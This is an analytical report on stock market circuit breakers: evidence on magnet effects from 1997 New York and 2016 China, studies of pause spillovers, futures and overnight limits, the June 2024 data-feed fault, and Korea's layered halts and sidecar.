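The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the futures regulator, had its staff measure how fast S&P 500 stocks fell and how much it cost to trade them. Their cost measure, the effective spread, is twice the gap between the price of a trade and the midpoint of the best bid and offer. For comparison, they used 23 October, a day with a smaller fall.

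| Time on 27 October | Average fall per minute | Effective spread | Effective spread on 23 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m. to 1:03 p.m. | 0.01% | 10.6 cents | 11.5 cents |
| 1:03 to 2:35 p.m. | 0.03% | 12.9 cents | 8.9 cents |
| 3:06 to 3:30 p.m. | 0.10% | 18.1 cents | 9.7 cents |

The staff found no clear magnet effect before the first halt. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow was within seven points of the threshold, but recovered about 70 points by 2:10. The later fall did not get steadily faster, and NYSE trading volume did not rise noticeably just before the halt.

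Before the second halt, by contrast, prices fell more than three times as fast as before the first, and trading cost nearly twice as much as at the same time on 23 October. A backlog of sellers from the first halt is not a convincing explanation, because the staff found no great build-up of orders during that halt and the reopening was orderly. Half of the NYSE's S&P 500 stocks were trading again within two minutes, compared with six minutes at the opening on 23 October.

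Even so, the staff concluded only that the second threshold "appears to have had some magnet effect". The steepest one-minute falls came at about 3:12, 3:14, 3:24 and 3:25, and the fall slowed just before 3:30, when a magnet effect should have been strong. The market was also more volatile by then for other reasons, and we can't separate their effect from the fear that the market would close using evidence from one afternoon.

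The staff were more confident that neither halt had been necessary. Trading systems were coping, few firms had problems, and most traders spent the first halt waiting for it to end. The early close could have been expensive if many options had been about to expire and firms had needed to adjust their positions. The next morning the Dow fell another 2.6% by 10:06, then recovered to close up 4.7%.

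### China, January 2016

China put its thresholds even closer together. After the wild price swings of 2015, its securities regulator introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 major stocks listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell 5% from the previous close. A 7% fall closed the market for the day.

The rule took effect on Monday 4 January 2016, and the index reached both thresholds that day. Chen and colleagues recount that it reached the second only seven minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. On Thursday 7 January the index reached both thresholds again, and the session lasted 30 minutes, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

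| | First halt | Market closes | Gap | Time from reopening to closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 2.6 points | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2 points | 7 minutes |
| US rules since 2012 | 7% | 20%, with another 15-minute halt at 13% | 13 points | No closure so far |

In both China and New York, trading resumed with the index close to the level that would shut the market for the day. Anyone who might need cash before the next day had good reason to sell immediately, and potential buyers had good reason to wait. Some analysts at the time blamed the selling on traders' unwillingness to hold shares through a suspension.

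The Chinese rule also fitted badly with the limits on single stocks. China already stopped most stocks from trading more than 10% above or below the previous day's close. If every stock in an index can fall at most 10%, the index can't fall further than that either. The new rule therefore closed the whole market to prevent, at most, another three percentage points of decline that day.

The new rule also made the market-wide halt take effect before the stock limits, whereas a selective approach would do the opposite. Both the stock limits and the index thresholds used the previous day's close, so in a fall that hit all stocks equally, the market always closed at 7% before any stock reached its 10% limit. The stock limits alone would have let investors keep trading every stock that was less than 10% down, but under the new rule a 7% fall in the index stopped trading even in stocks that had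 barely moved.

China's experience is strong evidence against that particular design, but it doesn't show how much of the selling the thresholds caused. Share prices were already falling before they hit the 5% threshold, and some of the later decline would have happened anyway. But the seven-minute fall is hard to explain without some rush to sell, and much the same thing happened three days later, which makes coincidence less likely.

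### Tests in the laboratory and on other exchanges

An experiment can compare the same market with and without halts, which history doesn't allow. Ackert and two colleagues did this in 2001 with three sets of rules. In one, a large price move closed the market for the rest of the trading period. In another, trading paused briefly, and in the third it never stopped. Participants traded faster when a halt was near, as Subrahmanyam's model predicts, but prices did not end up further from their expected value than in the market without halts. The prospect of a halt may therefore speed up trading without distorting prices.

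Evidence from real exchanges is mixed, according to the Government Office for Science review. Studies of price limits in Taiwan and Egypt found a magnet effect. Studies of Spanish stocks and of futures on Japan's Nikkei index did not, and one study of US Treasury bond futures found that the limits calmed trading. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz studied the 1997 halts and found that traders tried to bring their trades forward before a halt and placed fewer orders during it. They concluded that a closed market caused more uncertainty than a falling market that stayed open.

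*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018), a more recent study of pauses in fast electronic markets, reports that trading slowed instead of speeding up as prices approached the threshold. Volatility also fell, and falling prices even reversed. The results were similar whether or not the exchange had disclosed its limits. If fear of a halt were driving the selling, published limits should have had a larger effect than secret ones.

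The length of the stop is a likely explanation for the split. A daily price limit can keep sellers out for hours, while a pause in a modern electronic market usually lasts minutes. This explanation would also fit the two halts of October 1997, when the threat of a 30-minute stop had no clear effect but the threat of an early close seems to have had one. Length doesn't explain the results from Spain and Japan, so other details of the rules must matter too.

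### Is 7% too low for Level 1?

In 2016 a subcommittee of the SEC's Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee cited China's experience as a reason to raise Level 1 to around 10%. It argued that halts abroad had often acted as "a magnet rather than a cushion", and that selling in China had intensified as the market approached a 7% fall.

The comparison with China was loose because China's 7% threshold closed the market for the day, while a US Level 1 halt lasts 15 minutes. The closest US equivalent to the Chinese closure is Level 3, at 20%.

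In 2021, the MWCB Working Group replied to the subcommittee that evidence from March 2020 did not support a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The one member who had also sat on the 2016 subcommittee agreed. The index fell further after each of the four Level 1 halts but never reached Level 2 at 13%, and the group reasoned that prices had settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. It also noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without going on to 7%. The group drew no conclusion about 20% because it had no data.

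A further fall after a halt is almost no evidence for or against the magnet effect, which concerns what happens before the halt. Traders rushing to sell before a halt could push the index down 7%, and bad news could then extend the loss to 9%.

Three of the four halts also came so soon after the opening that there was little or no trading before them to study. The halt on 18 March offers a better test because the index fell toward the threshold slowly, but the group does not report whether it fell faster over the last one or two percentage points. The staff who studied 1997 did make this kind of comparison.

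The index's retreat on 11 March is only slightly more useful as evidence, because a magnet effect makes a halt more likely once the index is close to the threshold, but not certain.

The evidence about Level 2, the halt triggered by a 13% fall, is weaker than it looks. The index came within a percentage point of that threshold only on 16 March, when it began to fall again in the last 35 minutes of trading. Level 2 stops applying at 3:25 p.m., when those 35 minutes begin. If the day's low came after that, as the close of 12% down suggests, traders had no Level 2 halt to fear.

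March 2020 therefore shows no sign of a rush like the one in China, but it can't rule out a milder effect. The subcommittee's argument also doesn't justify a 10% threshold. A higher threshold would cause fewer halts, but traders could still hurry to sell as the index approached it. The wide gap between the US levels protects better against this, because a market that reopens after Level 1 is still far from the fall that would close it for the day.

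A rush toward Level 1 probably wouldn't trigger many single-stock pauses in large companies, because once the market has settled well below the previous close, Level 1 usually triggers before their bands do.

### What a pause does to other stocks

A pause in one stock could spread selling to others. Investors who can't sell the paused stock may sell similar ones instead. A fund that has lost money on it may have to sell other holdings to meet its lenders' demands. Market makers who used its price to value related stocks may offer worse terms on them. But a pause could also contain the selling, because computer programs and investors stop reacting to one stock's sharp price moves.

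The best-documented test comes from *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers* (Brugler, Linton and colleagues, 2018), a Bank of England working paper that covers 615 stocks on the London Stock Exchange in July and August 2011. If a stock's price moved beyond a set limit, usually 10% from the last auction price, the exchange paused trading in it for at least five minutes and then restarted with an auction.

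The paper shows why comparing stocks that paused with stocks that nearly did can mislead. A stock counts as a near miss only if it stays within its limit afterwards, so the comparison group leaves out stocks whose prices kept moving. When the paper applied an imaginary 7% limit, stocks that crossed it were significantly more volatile afterwards than stocks that just missed it, although no exchange had paused trading at 7%.

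They avoided most of this problem by looking at all the other stocks in the market. They used 169 pauses and 135 near misses, in which a stock came within one percentage point of its limit but did not cross it in the next 15 minutes. They matched each pause with the five near misses closest in date and time of day, then compared how the other stocks traded over the following 15 minutes.

| Effect of a pause on the other stocks | Estimate | Statistically significant at 5%? |
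|---|---|---|
| Volatility | About 7% lower | Yes, just |
| Gap between best bid and best offer | About 1% narrower | Yes |
| Number of trades | About 4% fewer | No |
| Value of trading | About 3% lower | No |
| Share of stocks moving in the same direction as the paused one | 2.3 percentage points higher | No |

Brugler and colleagues conclude that pauses may limit contagion between stocks, but the effect is smaller than they suggest. They describe the drop in volatility as about half a standard deviation, which they calculate by dividing an estimate in logarithms by the standard deviation of the unlogged values. Dividing by the standard deviation of the logged values instead gives a drop of about a seventh of a standard deviation.

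The other stocks were also about 3% less volatile in the 15 minutes before the pauses than before the near misses. That difference could easily be chance, but it is large compared with the 7% drop the paper attributes to the pauses. In a simpler regression, that drop was not significant at the 5% level.

Only a fall in the index can trigger a market-wide halt, so the direction in which other stocks move matters more for that halt than their volatility. The last row of the table is the study's closest measure of this direction. The estimate points slightly toward contagion but is too uncertain to show either contagion or containment.

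*Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) was more positive than the 2018 paper, describing the pauses as potentially effective tools for market-wide stability. Both papers cover the same exchange and the same two months, so the earlier one is not independent confirmation. The summer of 2011 was turbulent but, according to the 2018 paper, did not include market-wide stress as severe as that of August 2015.

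A US study, Bei Cui and Arie Gozluklu's *Intraday Rallies and Crashes: Spillovers of Trading Halts* (2016), points the other way. It examined 54 pauses under the rules that exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash and, according to Brugler and colleagues, found large price moves and heavy trading in other stocks. A stock had to move at least 10% within five minutes to trigger one of these pauses, which usually reflected trouble at one company, whereas the London paper deals with more general volatility.

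Other stocks can move sharply after a pause without the pause being the cause. If one bank's shares collapse on news of bad loans, shares in similar banks will probably fall whether or not the exchange pauses trading in the first. With only 54 pauses, it is also hard to find enough similar events without a pause to compare them with.

The London paper also summarises a study of news-related halts on the NYSE by Christine Jiang and two colleagues. They found that while a stock was halted, the gap between bids and offers widened in related stocks, and each trade moved their prices more. But traders also posted more of those shares for sale or purchase and traded them more often. Investors seem to have moved to related stocks to act on the news, which can bring those stocks' prices closer to the right level even if trading in them costs more.

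### Simulated markets

Researchers can simulate the same crash under different trading rules. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) simulates a market with one stock and 1,000 computer traders. Each trader in turn places an order for one share, based on the stock's underlying value, its recent price trend and some randomness. Partway through, 15% of orders are replaced by mistaken orders to sell at whatever price buyers are offering. As the price drops, other traders begin to sell automatically to limit their losses.

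One study compared two rules. Under a price limit, trading continues but nobody can sell at more than a set distance below an earlier price. Under a halt, a price move of the same size stops all orders for a while. The study tested 35 combinations of the permitted distance and the age of the earlier price, with 100 runs of each.

When both rules were too loose to matter, the price fell by about 2,050 from a starting value of 10,000. These are some of the results with tighter settings:

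| Permitted move | Age of the earlier price, in simulated steps | Average fall with a price limit | Average fall with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 315 | 315 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 302 | 207 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,296 | 869 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 2,194 | 1,954 |

The two rules worked equally well when the earlier price was 10,000 steps old, which was also how long unfilled orders lasted. With a more recent price, the limit moved down before those orders expired. Unfilled sell orders piled up at one limit after another, and buyers had to get through them before the price could recover. With a permitted move of 200 and a price only 1,000 steps old, the price limit made the fall slightly deeper than it was with no effective rule.

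Mizuta and Yagi checked this explanation by running a version that cancelled orders beyond the limit instead of letting them pile up. This removed almost all of the difference between the two rules in the second row of the table, but more than half of it remained in the third row. The pile of orders is therefore only part of the reason that halts did better.

The US bands are also based on a recent price, but such a wall is less likely to build up under them because the bands stop moving during a limit state and a pause ends in an auction. The US system is in effect a short price limit followed by a halt, a combination the simulation did not test.

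The simulation also makes halts look better than they may be in practice. The mistaken orders end at a fixed time whether or not the market is open, so a halt shortens the time they have to do damage. The computer traders don't try to sell before a halt, so there can be no magnet effect. Because there is only one stock, nobody can sell something else while it is halted. Mizuta and Yagi limit their preference for halts to mistaken orders in individual stocks.

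### Do pauses contain a fall or pass it on?

While a stock is paused, the index doesn't reflect any further loss in its value. But if investors sell other stocks instead, any resulting price falls lower the index immediately.

Suppose stocks that make up 10% of the index pause after falling 5%, when they would otherwise have fallen 9%. The pauses keep 0.4 percentage points of decline out of the index. If traders who can't sell the paused stocks sell others instead, and this pushes those other stocks down an extra 0.45 points, the benefit is roughly cancelled. A larger extra drop would leave the market closer to a Level 1 halt than it would have been without the pauses.

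The London results show no sign that a single pause causes such a broad fall on an ordinary day. So when one stock collapses on its own, a pause probably contains the damage, or at least doesn't add much to it. Many simultaneous pauses during a market-wide fall are more dangerous, because investors who urgently need cash can sell only the stocks that are still trading.

When paused stocks reopen, their delayed losses enter the index on top of any falls in the stocks that investors sold in their place. The combined fall could trigger a market-wide halt, but it may be too small if the displaced selling has reversed by then or the pauses have given buyers time to return.

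## What happens across futures, options and overnight trading?

During the regular trading day, a market-wide halt in stocks also stops index futures and options, though in March 2020 some trading in both continued after stocks stopped. Before 9:30 a.m. and after 4:00 p.m., each market has its own limits, though stocks have none for much of that time. The single-stock bands and the market-wide halt also rely on the same data feed, which carried wrong bands for almost an hour in June 2024.

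### Futures before the opening

S&P 500 futures trade overnight on CME, from 6:00 p.m. New York time until the stock market opens at 9:30 a.m. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), rather than the SEC, regulates CME, which sets its own price limits.

Until October 2020, the overnight limit was 5% in either direction. It was a price limit rather than a halt, so trading could continue at 5% down but not below it. Once traders thought the index was worth less than that, few would buy, so little trading took place even though the market was open.

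The 5% overnight limit on futures was tighter than the 7% trigger for stocks. If the index closed at 6,000, futures could fall no lower than 5,700 overnight, but a Level 1 halt required a fall to 5,580. If futures were stuck at 5,700 at 9:00 a.m., stocks might open 5% or 10% down, so traders couldn't tell whether the market was about to halt.

Futures were at this limit before the three early halts of March 2020, while the fund SPY, which had no such limit, kept falling. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by Optiver, a trading firm that deals in both products, reports that the two prices differed by more than 2% at times. Each time the futures limit ended at 9:30, the futures dropped to SPY's level.

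SPY's share of trading in S&P 500 products rose from about 4% to 20% while the futures were stuck at their price limit. Many investors who rely on futures could not switch to SPY, so they had no way to reduce their risk. Optiver gives the drop in total trading as half in one passage and nearly 90% in another, so its size is uncertain. Optiver also points out that a future at its limit still counts as open, so pricing programs may keep treating the stuck price as real.

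### What CME changed

The task force that reviewed the March halts asked CME for two changes, and both took effect on 12 October 2020. CME also added a short pause.

The overnight limit on futures is now 7% in either direction. CME (2020) told the CFTC that this would match the Level 1 threshold for stocks and improve price discovery before the opening. If futures are stuck at 7% down at 9:00 a.m., traders now know that a Level 1 halt is likely soon after 9:30. The wider limit lets futures prices reflect larger moves than before, but once prices reach it, traders still can't tell whether the market is worth 8% less or 12% less.

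The new pause depends on how fast the price moves. According to the futures broker AMP Futures (2020), trading stops for two minutes if the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour. Suppose futures are at 6,000 at 2:00 a.m. and drop past 5,790 by 2:40. Trading pauses until 2:42, and the price can then fall no further than 5,580. A steady 7% fall that takes more than two hours does not trigger the pause.

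Like the single-stock bands and the market-wide halt, one of these overnight limits uses a recent price and the other uses a price from the previous day. The overnight limits fit together better because CME sets both for the same product. If the market starts flat, a fast fall triggers the 3.5% pause before it reaches the 7% limit. But if the market has already drifted down 4%, the 7% limit is closer, so it comes first.

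CME also reopens its main index futures ten minutes into a Level 1 or Level 2 halt, five minutes before the auctions that reopen stocks. The futures give those auctions a current price for the market as a whole. That price was missing in March 2020, when the orders waiting for one large fund left an $18 range of possible prices.

The early start has a drawback that neither CME nor the task force discusses. For five minutes, anyone in a hurry to reduce their exposure to US shares has to use the futures, and the next downward limit is at 13%. A rush of selling could push futures prices too low, and the stock auctions might then set prices that are too low as well. CME reported no substantive opposition to the change. No market-wide halt occurred in the next five years, so the change was not tested in practice during that time.

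After a Level 3 closure, futures have a much longer head start. They used to stay closed until stocks opened at 9:30 a.m. the next business day. CME Group's *Amendments to Certain CME and CBOT Equity Index Futures Contracts* (2020), published the day after the fourth March halt, allowed them to reopen at 6:00 p.m. the same evening, or on Sunday evening after a Friday closure. Stocks can't trade until 4:00 a.m., so on most nights futures would trade for ten hours while stocks and SPY stayed closed.

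### The halt by conference call

When a market-wide halt looked likely in March 2020, the NYSE opened a conference call known as the Intermarket Bridge. Staff from the stock and futures exchanges, FINRA, the SEC, the CFTC and the main clearing organisations could join. On all four days when trading halted, the call began before the S&P 500 was down 7% and continued until every stock had reopened.

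CME needed that call because it did not subscribe to the consolidated data feed for stocks. Its staff waited for the NYSE to announce the halt, then stopped the futures by hand. According to the MWCB Working Group, this took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 futures and options on futures traded in between. CME let all those trades stand.

Traders with a fast connection to CME had a minute to trade futures on news of the stock halt, while shareholders could not trade their shares. The harm was probably small, because CME's futures have their own daytime downward limits at 7%, 13% and 20%, so nobody could sell far below the level at which stocks had stopped.

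The options exchanges received the halt messages, but they had to halt about 900,000 separate options, and some of their systems reacted late. The exchanges later cancelled about 5,000 trades, about 4,800 of them on Nasdaq's options exchanges.

Because CME kept its late trades and the options exchanges cancelled theirs, a trader who used both could be left with only one side of a hedged position. Suppose a firm bought options on an S&P 500 fund a few seconds after the halt and sold futures to offset the risk. The options exchange would cancel the purchase, but the futures sale would stand, and the firm would lose money if the market rose.

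The exchanges also differed in how they handled orders sent during the halt. Cboe's BZX exchange rejected new orders in the funds it listed until five minutes before the halt ended, while Cboe's other exchanges accepted orders and held them. Trading firms told the MWCB Working Group that such differences caused some uncertainty at first, though less after the first halt.

### New rules on messages and testing

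The MWCB Working Group asked all markets to reduce the number of trades they report after a halt begins. Nasdaq has since changed its options systems to remove the delay, according to the SEC. For off-exchange trades, FINRA's systems accept late reports of trades made before a halt but reject reports of trades timestamped during it, according to the CTA Plan.

Before 2020, the operators of the data feed ran four tests of the market-wide halt each year, and exchanges had to take part in at least two. Most exchanges only encouraged trading firms to join, but from 2018 the NYSE required the firms it designated for systems testing to take part in one test a year.

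In 2019, while preparing for the tests, exchanges found that after a Level 3 closure, one half of the data feed would have rejected the official closing prices of the stocks it covered, because its software treated them as trades made during a halt. The exchanges also had different plans for opening the next morning. They fixed both problems in March 2020, the month of the first halts under the present rules.

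The Working Group recommended that every exchange adopt a rule like the NYSE's. Designated firms would have to confirm that they could, or had tried to:

- receive and process the halt messages
- receive and process the messages that resume trading
- handle the related market data
- send orders after the halt as they normally would

The SEC wanted more than the NYSE's first version of the rule offered, and opened formal proceedings on it. That version did not require the exchange itself to take part in industry-wide tests, or anyone to keep checking whether the halt's design still suited the market. Under the rule the SEC approved in 2022, the NYSE must join every industry-wide test, and firms must tell the exchange if they could not process the messages. FindKnowDo's *FINRA, Nasdaq Propose Permanent Adoption of Pilot Program on Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* reports that FINRA and Nasdaq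 proposed similar testing rules.

These rules bind stock exchanges, FINRA and their members. None of the Working Group's four recommendations was for CME to automate its manual halt, although that was the slowest step the group described.

### The last 35 minutes

From 3:25 p.m., falls of 7% and 13% no longer stop trading. CME Group, SIFMA and the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, objected when the exchanges proposed this, as the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendments No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2012) records. They warned that the market would be exposed to a severe fall late in the day, and wanted a 13% fall after 3:25 to close the market until the next morning. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, was also concerned.

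The NYSE's parent company replied that a 15-minute halt so late would disrupt an orderly close at 4:00, and that the trial period would allow more study. But the objectors wanted an early close, not a 15-minute halt, so the company was answering a different proposal.

A halt that closes the market early would cancel the closing auction. Mutual funds use closing prices to value their shares, and options traders need a chance to unwind their hedges. SIFMA therefore wanted a special closing auction after such a halt. CME Group opposed holding one after a Level 3 closure because the auction might make prices even more erratic.

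The exchanges still have no such auction after Level 3. The official close for a stock listed on the NYSE is its last eligible trade on any exchange, but for a Nasdaq stock it is the last trade on Nasdaq, according to the CTA Plan. On a day the market fell 20%, funds would use prices from the worst moment of the selling.

A 13% closing trigger could also encourage people to sell before it was reached, as the threat of an early close seems to have done in October 1997. That is a better reason for keeping the present rule than the one the exchanges gave. The SEC noted that a 20% fall was already the smallest that could stop trading so late in the day. It approved the cutoff but asked for more public comment.

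On 16 March 2020, during the trial, the index fell in the last 35 minutes of trading after President Trump said that the virus might not be under control until July or August. It closed 12% down. A further fall of one percentage point would have taken it past Level 2 without triggering a halt.

### Overnight

Neither the single-stock price bands nor the market-wide halts in the US were designed for overnight trading. The table shows which protections apply at each hour, including the overnight price bands that the exchanges expect to start on 6 December 2026.

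| New York time | Single-stock bands | Market-wide halt | Index futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | Yes | At 7%, 13% and 20% | Halt with stocks |
| 3:25 to 4:00 p.m. | Yes, wider for large stocks from 3:35 | At 20% only | Halt with stocks |
| 4:00 to 9:00 p.m. | None | None | 7% limit and 3.5% pause from 6:00 p.m. |
| 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. | From December 2026 | None | 7% limit and 3.5% pause |
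| 4:00 to 9:30 a.m. | None | None | 7% limit and 3.5% pause |

The exchanges proposed the new bands as they prepared for almost 24-hour trading, and the SEC approved them in August 2026. The bands apply Sunday through Thursday nights, according to PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Add Safety Bands for After-Hours Stock Swings* (2026).

The bands stop at 4:00 a.m., so they don't cover the five and a half hours before the 9:30 opening. On 9 March 2020, SPY was already down 7% at about 9:10 a.m. If the same fall happened today, no limit would apply in the stock market until 9:30, and the December change won't alter that.

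In a poll by the exchange MEMX, 74% of the member firms that answered wanted price bands during all open hours. MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading* (2025) supports longer coverage but expresses doubt that single-stock pauses would help at night if the bands used a fixed reference price. During the day, the auction after a pause moves the band, but a band with a fixed reference price would stay where it is, so a pause would only stop the trading still possible inside it.

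The December change does not add a market-wide halt overnight. In October 2011, CME Group and Chilton suggested applying the market-wide halt after hours, and the SEC deferred the idea to the trial period. Optiver made the same proposal after March 2020, asking that stocks and futures have the same halts before the opening.

The main obstacle to a market-wide halt overnight is finding a reliable trigger. The program that detects a 7% fall uses S&P 500 values only from 9:30 a.m. An index based on overnight trades would rely on old prices for many stocks and thinly traded prices for the rest, so a few orders could distort it. Futures trade more heavily at night, but the Working Group rejected them as a trigger because one large order can move their price. Futures also can't fall more than 7% overnight, so they could never show a 13% fall.

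Optiver also suggested measuring the daytime halts from the opening auctions instead of the previous close, with triggers of perhaps 4%, 8% and 12%. This would prevent a repeat of 16 March 2020, when trading halted one second after the opening. If the market opened 7% down, it would halt about 10.7% below the previous close and again at 14.4%. But if it opened flat, it would halt after a 4% fall, and the Working Group thought even 5% was too low. Optiver also makes its money from trading, which gives it an interest in keeping markets open.

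The task force considered a milder change, in which the exchanges would skip Level 1 and halt only at 13% if futures were already down 7% before 9:30. The old 5% limit made this impossible because it kept futures from falling that far before the opening. The task force kept the rule as it was, partly because the next crash might start with news that breaks right at the opening.

Overnight trading in stocks also complicates a Level 3 closure. Under the 2020 procedures, the listing exchanges release stocks between 3:35 and 4:00 a.m. the next day. If they keep that timetable, stocks would miss the whole overnight session after a 20% fall, while futures would trade from 6:00 p.m. If they instead release stocks in time for 9:00 p.m., trading would resume with the new bands and no market-wide halt.

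### One data feed for both levels

On Monday 3 June 2024, the price of Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares appeared to fall 99.97%, from $627,400 to $185.10. Sharecast's *NYSE technical glitch prompts trading halt on Berkshire Hathaway shares* (2024) reported that the company's Class B shares were down only 1.1%. Trading also paused in other companies, including the restaurant chain Chipotle and the mining company Barrick Gold.

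The Stack (2024) quotes the official account, a short statement from the Consolidated Tape Association (CTA), which runs the data feed for stocks listed outside Nasdaq. Between 9:30 and 10:27 a.m. the CTA had a problem with its price bands that "may have been related to a new software release". It fixed the problem by switching to a second data centre that still used the old version.

The CTA listed the stocks whose pauses might have resulted from wrong bands. The Lewiston Tribune (2024) reports 40 stocks and FTF News reports 49, perhaps because the CTA corrected its list. The NYSE then had to work out which pauses had been correct. According to Pringle (2024), purchases of Berkshire shares at the false price were to be cancelled.

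Joe Saluzzi of Themis Trading objected to the CTA's explanation, telling Markets Media (2024) that wrong bands alone could not explain trades at such prices. Anyone selling Berkshire shares would normally have sold to all the buyers offering hundreds of thousands of dollars before anyone could buy at $185, and the CTA's statement doesn't explain why that didn't happen. James Angel asked how an exchange could cancel a pause afterwards. Even if the exchange reverses trades, traders can't get back the time they lost during the pause.

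The fault affected only single-stock bands, but the program that triggers market-wide halts runs on the same feed. It also sends its warning to Nasdaq's half of the feed, so a serious failure could affect every US stock. The same software error could make the bands wrong and cause the program to miss a market-wide fall or report one that hadn't happened, so the market-wide halt is a poor backup for the bands.

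Bad trades could also trigger a market-wide halt by distorting the index, which uses prices from the consolidated feed. If stocks that made up 7.1% of the S&P 500 appeared to lose 99% of their value, the index would fall 7% and the market would halt. S&P's checks on individual stocks might catch such prices, but a check strict enough to reject every false collapse could also reject a real one.

ThinkAdvisor's *NYSE Fixes Issue That Showed 99% Drops, Triggered Trading Halts* (2024) reports that a few days earlier, the S&P 500 index had no live prices for an hour. If the feed operator received no values either, a 7% fall during that hour would not have triggered a halt. Within about a week, the market had wrong data for its single-stock bands and no public data for its market-wide trigger. The damage was limited because neither failure happened during a crash.

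Exchanges have a rule for a broken feed. Amendments to the data-feed plans, which the SEC described in 2021, include a "SIP Halt" among the reasons for halting trading in a stock everywhere (SIP is the industry's name for the feed's processor). But a stopped feed is easier to notice than one carrying wrong numbers. On 3 June the feed kept sending messages, and the wrong bands lasted 57 minutes.

The CTA could recover because its second data centre had not yet received the new software. If it had updated both at once, switching between them would probably not have helped. A backup running the same software protects against a power cut or a broken machine, but not against a mistake in the program.

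CME's manual halt has a similar advantage. If the feed sent a false message that the index was down 7%, stocks and options would stop trading automatically, but CME's staff would still be waiting for confirmation on the conference call and might notice that their own futures had hardly moved.

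## How do other countries arrange their layers?

Most countries that halt trading use the same two kinds of stop as the United States, one for single stocks and one for the whole market. South Korea has a third, a five-minute suspension of program trading known as a sidecar. Its stock market swung so violently in 2026 that the exchange used all three again and again. Thailand, India and the European Union have arranged their layers differently. (All times from here on are local.)

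*Circuit Breakers*, by Gomber, Clapham and colleagues, surveyed exchanges worldwide in 2016. Of those that replied, 86% had some kind of halt, up from 60% in a 2008 survey. In stock markets, 72% of the mechanisms were either market-wide halts or volatility interruptions, which are short stops in one stock. In derivatives markets, the most common arrangement (40%) was to coordinate with the related stock market.

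The United States measures single-stock moves from a recent price and market-wide moves from an older one, which is also the usual arrangement elsewhere. Only volatility interruptions used a moving reference price, usually together with a fixed one. The other mechanisms used a fixed price, such as the previous day's close. About a third of the stock-market mechanisms (15 of 47) reacted only to falls.

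Of the 29 exchanges that answered the question, 20 favoured coordination between exchanges, but only 32% of exchanges with halts coordinated them with anyone else. Three exchanges kept their exact thresholds secret so that nobody could trigger a halt on purpose.

### Korea's three layers

The Korea Exchange runs two main stock markets, KOSPI for larger companies and KOSDAQ for smaller ones, each with an index of the same name. The market-wide rules below come from the exchange's *Circuit Breakers in stock market* and its matching rules for KOSDAQ. The single-stock rules also come from the exchange. The sidecar details come from Lee (2026), *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, and DigitalToday (2026).

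| Mechanism | Trigger | What stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic volatility interruption | A move of 3% from the last trade for members of the KOSPI 200 index, 6% for most other stocks | Continuous trading in that stock | 2-minute auction |
| Static volatility interruption | A move of 10% from the last auction price | Continuous trading in that stock | 2-minute auction |
| KOSPI sidecar | KOSPI 200 futures up or down 5% for one minute | Program orders in the direction of the move | 5 minutes |
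| KOSDAQ sidecar | KOSDAQ 150 futures up or down 6%, and the KOSDAQ 150 index 3% the same way, for one minute | Program orders in the direction of the move | 5 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, level 1 | Index down 8% for one minute | All stocks in that market, with related futures and options | 20 minutes, then a 10-minute auction |
| Market-wide halt, level 2 | Index down 15%, and 1% below its value at the first halt | The same | The same |
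| Market-wide halt, level 3 | Index down 20%, and 1% below its value at the second halt | The same | Rest of the day |

The exchange measures the price moves that trigger the sidecar and the market-wide halts from the previous day's close. It can use the sidecar and each level of the market-wide halt once a day. Neither the sidecar nor the first two halt levels can start in the last 40 minutes of trading, from 2:50 p.m. Separately, no stock can trade more than 30% above or below its previous close, according to the broker moomoo.

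The two volatility interruptions catch different kinds of price movement. If a KOSPI 200 stock last traded at 100,000 won and the next order would trade at 97,000, the dynamic interruption starts an auction. If the stock opens at 100,000 and slides 100 won at a time, no single step is large enough to trigger it, but the static interruption stops the stock at 90,000. The American bands would not stop that slide if it was slow enough.

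Korean stocks stop trading far more often than American ones. Korea's market of about 2,700 stocks had 400 interruptions in regular hours on 14 September 2026. The much larger US market averaged about 43 pauses a day in 2025. A two-minute auction disrupts trading less than a five-minute pause, so the Korea Exchange can use a more sensitive trigger.

That evening the exchange opened a new after-hours session, from 4:00 to 8:00 p.m., and had 1,637 more interruptions. Korea JoongAng Daily's *KRX after-hours market triggers volatility brakes 1,600 times on debut* attributes them to thin trading, in which even a small order could move a price sharply. Overall volatility was lower than during the day, at 2.9% against 4.1% for KOSPI stocks, so many of the stops must have come from price gaps between consecutive trades. US exchanges could face the same problem when their overnight bands begin, although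 those bands are designed differently.

### How the sidecar is meant to work

A sidecar cuts one of the links between futures and stocks. If heavy selling pushes KOSPI 200 futures down 5% while the stocks themselves are down only 4%, trading programs can buy the cheaper futures and sell the more expensive stocks, which passes the fall on to the stock market. The exchange suspends the programs' sell orders for five minutes to slow this down. Futures trading and ordinary stock orders continue. After a sharp rise, the exchange suspends program buying instead.

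Program trading also keeps futures and stock prices consistent. If futures keep falling during the suspension, the gap between them and stocks can widen, giving program traders more reason to sell when the five minutes end. The sidecar delays that selling, which is useful only if a temporary shortage of buyers caused the fall in futures.

Unlike the US levels, Korea's sidecar and market-wide halt seem designed to trigger in sequence. Both are measured from the previous day's close, and futures normally stay near the index, so a 5% fall in futures usually suspends program selling before an 8% fall in the index halts the whole market.

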